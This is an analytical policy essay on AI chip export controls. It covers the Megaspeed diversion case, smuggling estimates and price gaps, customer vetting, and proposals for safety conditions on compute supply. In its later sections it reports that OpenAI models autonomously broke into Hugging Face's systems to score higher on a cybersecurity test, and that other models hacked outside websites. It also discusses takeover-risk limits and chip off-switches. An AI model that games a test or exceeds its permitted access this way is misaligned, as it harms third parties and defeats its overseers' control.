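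Bloomberg found the Blackwell hardware in Shanghai through loan filings. Two Chinese companies had pledged Nvidia hardware as security for loans, and the filings for one loan contained a rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted this hardware. Sellers and BIS could search Chinese loan filings too, and sellers have the delivery records that Bloomberg lacked.

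### Seventeen months to a listing

The US government took much longer than Nvidia to act publicly against Megaspeed. BIS began investigating in 2024, and sometime after June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers. In October 2025 Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter warning Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed. BIS added the company to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had put it on its own list.

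Officials disagree about the reason for the delay in listing Megaspeed. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick since autumn 2025 and that he resisted for fear of increasing trade tensions with China. The Commerce Department denied a reported exchange in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed wasn't listed. Bessent then said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all favoured a listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. He added that "Commerce has the pen", according to Lotz (2026) in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*.

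The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, telephoned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025. Teter asked whether the agency had been involved when Singapore's police detained Alice Huang for questioning. The sources say that in the following weeks BIS staff had to start sending all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, but they did not know whether Teter had asked for this. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer their questions and seek guidance. Late in 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its Megaspeed investigation, and the sources say BIS has made no progress since.

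The listing is not a finding of guilt. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. It listed six other companies at the same time, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identifies as Alibaba's subsidiary. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips because BIS left out a designation that would extend the listing to foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware seems to have the better argument about accelerators.

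For more than a year, Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, even though Nvidia had stopped selling to it and federal agents were investigating it. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, although officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. A small reseller that relied on the list in good faith might have supplied any of these companies.

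Authorities in Asia say their inquiries are still open. Megaspeed says Singapore's inquiry ended earlier in 2026 without action against it, but Singapore's police said in the autumn that theirs was continuing. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to determine whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of the chips it imported. The ministry says it never gave the company an export permit, which re-exporting the chips has required since July 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips. A full count, checked against the server makers' records, would show whether any are missing, but not who has been using the rest.

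### A conflict of interest at the top

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, during a board inquiry into his ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, served as interim chief executive until the board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government denies this, and no public evidence settles the matter.

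The chief executive's ties matter to buyer screening if they influenced how Nvidia treated a customer, and there is no public evidence that they did. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list while Huang was in charge, which suggests the company could act against the customer. However, shipments reportedly continued, and Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026), but he also urged Nvidia to complete its investigation into its compliance with export controls.

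A conflict of this kind can do harm even if no one gives an improper instruction. An analyst who knows that the chief executive is close to a customer may hesitate to recommend refusing it, and may accept a weak explanation for a missing document. The usual remedy is for the executive to disclose the connection and leave the decision to others. Nvidia has formed a board committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to another board committee. These changes should make it easier to refuse a large customer, provided the compliance officer can stop a sale without asking the chief executive.

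### Cases in court

BIS and the Justice Department said in their joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Those cases involve different weaknesses from the Megaspeed case.

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors have indicted executives and employees over the alleged smuggling of about $2.5 billion of restricted hardware to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro-tied execs used Thailand government entity to ship Nvidia AI GPUs*. The charges have not been proven in court. Bloomberg reported that the group allegedly used an organization linked to the Thai government and that Alibaba received restricted servers.

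Know-your-customer checks depend on the seller wanting to know who the customer is. If the charges are true, people inside the seller already knew, and more documents from the buyer would have made no difference. Someone independent of the sales staff would have had to check the end user. A buyer with links to a friendly government also looks safe in an ownership check, so it is more important to check its purpose and site. An order far larger than a public body could use would have been a visible warning.

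In Singapore, the failed check was the buyer's statement that it would use the servers itself. Police said in July 2026 that three Aperia group companies would face fraud charges. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that police allege Aperia's officers falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors have treated the alleged lie as a fraud on the suppliers.

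Aperia was an official Nvidia cloud partner, which may have reassured the server makers. Bloomberg traced 22 servers that Aperia bought from Dell to a Shanghai company founded by Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. It is unclear how they got there. Dell stopped selling to the group in February 2025 over concerns about diversion, the same month police arrested Aperia's chief executive. In December 2024, The Information had already reported that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

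Two American cases have ended in guilty pleas. In one, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and had received more than $50 million from China to help pay for them. A check on the source of the buyer's money could have caught this, but the seller had less reason to make that check on a domestic sale.

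Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay about $140 million. It had supplied a Chinese military university on the Entity List that ordered under another name. According to the Justice Department, employees in China knew who the customer was, and a sales manager there warned colleagues to be careful how they named it in emails. The case did not involve AI chips, but it is the clearest example of a check failing because the company kept selling after its staff had identified the customer.

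### How many chips got through

Court cases reveal only part of the smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate relies heavily on reports of individual deals and on assumptions about unreported ones, so the range is wide and the median is best read as a rough indication of scale. The New York Times later cited experts who thought that smugglers had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips in all.

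Individual cases can change such an estimate a great deal. At the 2023 price of about $46,000 for each H100 in a server, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would buy around 54,000 chips, more than five times the low end for a whole year. Bloomberg attributes 136,000 chips, nearly as many as the median, to Megaspeed, one of the most prominent suspected cases. These add nothing to the total if Megaspeed still has all of them, but if it doesn't, the total could be much higher than an estimate based on smaller deals would suggest.

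Even the median estimate of diverted chips is a small share of the world's total, which equalled about 44 million H100s of deployed AI compute in mid-2026. That share overstates how well the checks work, because most chips go to a few very large companies that would never have diverted them. Screening matters among the smaller Asian buyers, and nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold to them or the share that were diverted.

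A rising number of prosecutions doesn't show whether the checks work, because it could mean that smuggling has increased or that investigators have become better at finding it. A better measure would be how cases were first discovered. In the Megaspeed case, the vendor reported nothing wrong after its visits, and the concerns came from government monitoring, customs data and journalists. This comparison is somewhat unfair to vendors, though, because the public doesn't hear about the suspicious buyers they quietly refuse.

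### What the price gap shows

Prices give independent evidence about the controls. In October 2026 a rack of B300 chips cost about $600,000 outside China and $2.8 million inside it, or 4.7 times as much. (At that price the "rack" is probably a single server with eight chips. Megaspeed's orders, as Reuters reported them, work out at about $3.45 million for each Blackwell system.)

If anyone could ship chips to China freely, traders would do so until prices there and abroad differed only by freight and taxes. The gap is $2.2 million, so something is limiting supply, and the export controls are the obvious explanation. Chinese buyers who pay the higher price get far fewer chips than their foreign competitors for the same money.

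The same gap is also what a smuggler stands to earn. Suppose someone buys four racks for $2.4 million and loses three of them to customs, informers or dishonest partners. Selling the fourth for $2.8 million still leaves $400,000 before other costs. In general, a smuggler who loses a share *p* of the racks breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × $2.8 million = $0.6 million,

which gives *p* ≈ 79%. Checks that stopped half of all attempts would greatly reduce the flow of chips without making the business unprofitable. Fear of prison may deter people more than the loss of the goods.

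Stricter checks can increase the incentive to evade them. If they reduce supply while demand stays the same, the price of chips in China rises and each successful shipment earns more. The checks may still reduce the number of chips that get through, but a vendor needs to keep improving them as the reward for evading them grows.

The gap between chip prices inside and outside China is a poor measure of how many chips are getting through. It could be equally wide with 20,000 smuggled chips a year or with 200,000, if demand were higher in the second case. It can also widen for reasons unrelated to smuggling. After the November 2026 rule restricted Chinese tenants, data centres across Asia hurried to offer their spare capacity to American customers and rental rates fell, according to Freedom Bunker. Chips could then become cheaper outside China and more expensive inside it, as companies that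 had lost their rented capacity tried to buy chips instead.

Black-market prices are hard to verify because sellers may exaggerate and few sales are public. In the Shanghai loan filings, one company pledged a GB300 rack for a loan of about $14 million, roughly four times the price of a Blackwell system in Megaspeed's records. That ratio is close to the reported black-market one, but the comparison is rough because the lender may have had other security and the systems may not be identical.

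### Testing the checks with invented customers

Researchers have measured compliance with financial KYC rules directly. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe an experiment in which they posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing who owned them. They emailed over 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, sending more than 7,400 emails across 182 countries. Under international standards, such firms should establish who the real owner is.

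Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents at all. The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made firms more careful. Mentioning the international rules did not help. Firms asked for documents less often when the supposed client offered to pay extra for secrecy. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

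The result matters to chip sellers because a buyer's file usually begins with company documents, and the firm that formed the company may never have asked who owned it. The effect of offering extra money is also worrying because diverting a rack can earn $2.2 million.

The percentages themselves don't apply to Nvidia or Dell. The firms in the experiment sold a cheap product by email, whereas a chip vendor negotiates for months over an order worth millions and may visit the site. The researchers counted replies to a first email, and some firms might have asked for documents later, before completing the sale. The emails are also more than a decade old. The closest comparison is a reseller that supplies a few servers at a time to customers it never meets.

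The method would apply to chip sellers better than the numbers would. BIS or an independent auditor could send sellers invented applications containing known red flags, such as an owner with no visible means or an order too large for the site's power supply, and record how many sellers noticed. With 100 such applications, a measured detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is crude but better than a guess.

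Such a test would work best for the checks a seller makes remotely. An auditor can invent a shareholder for very little money, but faking a finished data centre with engineers and a power contract would be expensive. To test site visits, the auditor would need a real operator to cooperate, for example by removing a few servers to see whether the vendor's inspectors noticed.

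## Whether vetting by vendors can control who trains large models

A vendor could catch every smuggler and still have no say over the most powerful AI models, because the companies that train them buy or rent their chips openly. To control who trains large models, somebody has to be able to prevent a particular training run. Take a developer that plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for which it needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. A working control would have to do five things:

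- identify everyone able to carry out such a run, whether they own the chips or rent them
- reveal the run before it begins, because the developer can copy a finished model and use it elsewhere
- apply a standard to the developer and the planned model
- refuse the chips, or stop the run after it has started
- make somebody answer for the decision, both to a developer wrongly refused and to people harmed by a wrong approval

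The right standard for vetting buyers depends on its purpose. Asking about ownership and nationality makes sense for a security control, which should keep computing power away from hostile governments and criminals. A safety control should prevent anyone, however respectable, from training a model that they can't contain.

### How the existing checks score

| Check | Identifies everyone? | Gives notice? | Applies a safety standard? | Can refuse or stop? | Who answers for it? |
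|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's rationing of chips | Partly: its own large customers | Partly: of the order, not the run | No: funding and site readiness | Can refuse new chips | The vendor, to its shareholders |
| Vendor's vetting of owners and sites | Partly: reportedly, some Asian buyers | Partly: of the order, not the run | No: ownership and honesty | Can refuse new chips | The vendor, with no known outside appeal |
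| US export licence | Partly: foreign buyers and sites | Partly: if the application states the use | No: national security | Can refuse the export | BIS, under published rules |
| Cloud provider's checks on tenants | Partly: its tenants, not its own laboratory | Partly: of large reservations | No: payment, fraud and ownership | Can do both | The provider, under its contract |
| Checks after delivery | Partly: mainly neoclouds outside the US | No | No: location and identity of the chip | Can only hold back the next shipment | The vendor or operator, if BIS audits |

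None of these checks applies a safety standard. The safeguards Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 don't either, because the company designed them to "combat smuggling and diversion", according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Vendors are better at getting early notice, because they negotiate large orders months ahead. But they learn only about the computing capacity being bought. A developer could use it to serve an old model for a year, then start a large training run without telling anyone.

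Among vendors, only cloud providers can stop a training run that has started. Heim and Egan found in 2023 that chip sellers could not do this after delivery. Nvidia's monitoring software is read-only, so it doesn't give the company that ability.

Congress has begun to hold Nvidia accountable for its past sales. On 1 December 2026, House committee leaders questioned Jensen Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases he heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Huang also said he had regularly deleted messages, but promised to keep them from now on.

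Two days later, Huang told senators he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). A seller that hadn't investigated its customers closely could say the same in good faith. These hearings were about chips reaching China, and no procedure requires a vendor to explain why it supplied an American laboratory.

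### Who should decide

Some people think the few companies that make advanced chips are the obvious place to apply a standard. Egan and Heim recount that by 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued that the United States should let only those who accept minimum standards use its best chips. Vendors already question their buyers, and they can act without waiting for a legislature. For instance, Nvidia's reported limit on cloud providers' Chinese business came before BIS's rule on remote access.

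The shortage adds to the vendors' power. CNAS (2026), the Washington research organisation that estimated chip smuggling, finds that chip manufacturing is becoming the binding constraint on how fast AI companies can expand, so a laboratory that Nvidia refused would struggle to get chips elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says they should keep the supply chain concentrated. Inspectors have fewer places to watch when new chips come from few sources. The paper recommends limiting exports of chipmaking equipment to preserve this advantage. Its advice is for governments, though, and doesn't by itself justify letting the vendors choose the standard.

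Others want the government to set the rules for who may train large models. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, for example, cloud providers would only report and enforce what the government decided. A public rule binds every seller, so strict sellers don't lose business to lax ones, and a refused developer knows whom to appeal to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) extends the idea internationally by proposing that countries regulate their own frontier developers and export advanced chips only to countries that do the same.

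Some politicians who may have no interest in licensing models support government oversight because they distrust Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, asked at the December hearing whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang told the senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to "comply fully".

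However, a government can misuse a licence. In March 2026 US officials were considering a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said it could help prevent diversion, but that its breadth raised concerns that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. A public agency can also be slower than a vendor. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had blocked it.

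A third group prefers measurements to paperwork. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. It adds that strong controls built into the chips may one day make it unnecessary to locate them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator, so that the chip works only with a valid authorization. Several independent bodies could hold the keys, and all would have to agree before the chip ran. Unlike a sales contract, the security blocks would still work after the chip was resold.

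Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined 20 hardware mechanisms and rated them on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature. They include on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and enforcement built into the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is adoption, not technical feasibility. Both may be right about different devices, since a location check is much simpler than proof of a training run. But until the harder devices exist, a government that trusts only technical verification has to wait. Even with those devices, it would have to decide which runs to allow, because a meter can only show whether a developer has kept to a limit.

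Finally, some people object to any restrictions on access to compute. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that a ban on all chip sales to China would push the country to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia stands to gain from those sales, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Even *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, which favours export conditions, acknowledges that they encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute, and rival supply chains.

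Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view, that selling chips to China would help Chinese chipmakers. The Korea Times also reports that Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. If Beijing turns away American chips it could have, it probably wants its own chip industry regardless of US policy, which weakens Huang's argument.

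The objection that vetting favors incumbents is stronger for small buyers than for frontier developers. At the 2023 price of about $46,000 each, 160,000 H100s cost $7.4 billion, so a $10 million audit would add less than 0.2%. Imitators and newcomers worry more about discretion than about fees, because a vendor or an agency could delay a newcomer on grounds it would never apply to an existing customer. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped exports to a middle tier of countries while requiring American hyperscalers to keep at least half of their computing capacity at home. Such a rule would have given more weight to a company's size and nationality than to how carefully it developed AI.

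### The buyers who pass most easily

In July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting autonomously, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* reports that by October both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of models acting in unintended ways, including several hacks of outside websites.

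A vendor that checked identities would not have refused either company. Both are American, with well-known investors and enough money or credit to fill large data centres. They are also the customers a vendor most wants. The developers of the most capable models, whose mistakes could do the most damage, therefore pass a vendor's checks most easily.

Identity checks are still useful, even though they do very little to prevent accidents. Keeping anonymous buyers away from large clusters makes it more likely that somebody can be held accountable afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents, whereas a developer hiding behind a shell company might have told nobody.

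Huang has said he would go further than checking identities. Asked in October whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, he replied "It's a hypothetical, but yes," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He said he would talk to the company first, and that there was a limit to how far Nvidia would judge what others did with a general-purpose technology. A month earlier, he had said that laboratories unable to control their systems should shut down, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026).

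Huang called the case hypothetical three months after the Hugging Face breach. He described the industry's troubles as growing pains, so he may reasonably have seen the breach as an accident that OpenAI had learned from. But a developer can't tell from his answer what would count as unsafe, who at Nvidia would decide, or how to get its supply back. Huang had also said in September that no new laws were needed (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*). If vendors rarely judge their customers and legislators don't intervene, the decision is left almost entirely to the developers.

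### A design for safety conditions on supply

Vendors could reply that nothing stops them from adding safety to their list of questions. The following invented design shows what that would involve.

| Element | Condition |
|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Any group of companies under common control with more than 50,000 H100s or their equivalent, owned and rented chips together |
| Notice | The developer announces any run above 10²⁶ operations 30 days before it starts |
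| Evidence | A published safety framework, and an outside audit of how the developer tests, contains and guards its models |
| Who checks | Auditors approved by a public body; the vendor sees only whether the developer's certificate is valid |
| After a breach | 30 days to fix the problem, then no new chips, then suspension of rented capacity used for training |
| Appeal | An independent panel decides within 30 days |

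At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Their combined TPP is about 790 million, about 66 times the BIS threshold for Chinese tenants, so the rule would rarely affect universities and ordinary companies. It would cover few owners. If the world has the equivalent of 44 million H100s and the five largest owners still hold 71% of them, the others have about 12.8 million, enough for at most 255 owners with 50,000 each. Most own far fewer, so the true number must be much lower. Auditors would also have to check some large tenants who own no chips.

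Requiring an audit matters more than requiring a published safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frameworks before their models broke into outside systems, so a condition that required only a framework would have changed nothing. An auditor could test whether a model under evaluation can reach outside systems. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft rents out chips and also develops models, called in October for independent audits, tamper-proof records and disclosure of major failures.

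The hypothetical design's response to a breach resembles the one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which developers stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities and resume when they reach agreed safety thresholds. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause. The hypothetical design would have required it to satisfy an auditor before expanding again.

Some proposals already include conditions that continue after a sale. The licensing system that US officials considered in March 2026 would have exempted some installations of fewer than 1,000 chips if the exporter monitored them and the recipient used software to keep them from being linked into a larger cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by American officials. These conditions concerned security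 and applied only abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal by Van Beek that is closer to a safety condition. It would require continuous licensing of the chips that power a defined class of frontier models, with tamper-resistant modules to prevent evasion.

### Testing the design

During a shortage, a vendor can hold back the order for 50,000 H100s, worth about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices, and sell the chips to another buyer. But Nvidia can't so easily replace a developer that it has invested in or whose lease it has guaranteed, and that developer might move its later orders to Google or AMD. Nvidia would therefore have good reason to accept a weak certificate from such a customer.

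A cloud provider may be biased the other way. Microsoft supplies chips to its own Copilot assistant before customers of its Azure cloud, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). A provider this short of chips might be glad to suspend a tenant that competes with its own products. Leaving the judgement to outside auditors would help with both problems, provided the developer doesn't choose or pay them. A fee of 0.1% on the $2.3 billion order would raise $2.3 million to help fund their work.

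Nvidia also couldn't run the scheme alone, because a developer without a certificate could try to buy chips elsewhere. But if Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed to refuse the same customer, they would risk being accused of a group boycott, which competition authorities treat much more severely than one seller's refusal. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law, and Heim and Egan suggested that companies could report to the government without telling one another. A law requiring the certificate would solve most of this problem, but it would also turn the vendors' condition into a state licence, and vendors would only check certificates and report sales.

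Vendor vetting is also hard to apply to Google, which designs accelerators and trains frontier models on them, because Google would have to withhold chips from itself. A foundry such as TSMC could ask for the certificate before making chips that a company designed for itself, but a refusal would also hurt that company's outside cloud customers. Applying the rule directly to the developer would be simpler.

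Chips already in use are the hardest to control through vendor vetting. The world's 44 million H100 equivalents could in principle support 275 simultaneous runs of 160,000 chips each. A developer that owned 500,000 could carry out three such runs after its vendor cut it off, though it would fall behind its competitors. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a developer cut off with 2% of the total would have about 0.6% a year later. A supply ban would therefore do serious commercial harm to the developer, but would not stop it from finishing the run that prompted the ban.

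Cloud providers could do more, because most frontier developers don't own their chips and a provider can suspend a customer within hours. To stop a developer that owns its chips, the vendor would need something like an embedded off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and make, and even longer to replace older chips.

A fixed threshold would also become less effective over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given model each year. A model that takes 50,000 H100s to train today would take 6,250 after three years, at a cost of about $290 million. The government could lower the threshold to match, but then up to about 2,000 owners outside the largest five might need audits, by the same calculation as before. If it left the threshold unchanged, smaller developers could train today's most dangerous models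 without an audit in three years. The delay would still be useful, because the audited developers would encounter each danger first and others could prepare for it. Ansari also considers distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, a threat to controls based on compute.

### Proposals to slow AI development through chips

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone together don't exist (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei, himself a large buyer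 of computing power, had written in a June essay on his own site that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough".

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, makes chips central to such an effort. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Its plan would track 98.5% of chips and keep them at audited sites, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% of the chips in use in mid-2026 would equal 660,000 H100s, enough for four training runs of 160,000 each. A cheat would have to gather the chips in one place without anyone noticing the power supply, which is much harder than hiding them separately. As Buteau points out in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the plan assumes that the most dangerous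 progress needs scarce chips and large, visible data centres. According to the summary, that assumption would hold for about ten years, until computing power that nobody can track becomes feasible.

Chip supply may have little effect on the pace of AI development. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policies on chip production would make little difference, though it allows that export controls probably would matter.

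*How to pace the US frontier*, also by AI Futures Project, makes proposals for the United States alone that rely much less on vendors. One would regulate how developers divide the compute they already have. A developer might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. Having to publish would discourage the developer from passing off other work as safety research, since its competitors would benefit from that work too. A developer with 500,000 H100s would have 25,000 left for making its models more capable. Those could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, so the rule would slow the developer but not stop it.

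Unlike a condition on new sales, an allocation rule of this kind covers chips installed years ago and chips that a developer designed for itself. But it requires much closer inspection, because auditors with the access of a privileged employee would have to confirm that the outside customers were real and that the developer wasn't training on data from serving them.

The group would ideally have independent assessors estimate the risk of each developer's work and enforce a maximum. Its illustrative limit is a chance of about 1% a month of an irreversible AI takeover, which it admits is enormously high compared with the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour that American regulators set for catastrophic aircraft failures. It also warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. The group drew up these proposals in about a week and calls them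 tentative.

A chip vendor cannot estimate the chance of a takeover and has no right to place staff in every laboratory it supplies. Its delivery records would still be useful to auditors, because a developer required to divide its compute by fixed percentages would have a reason to underreport its chips.
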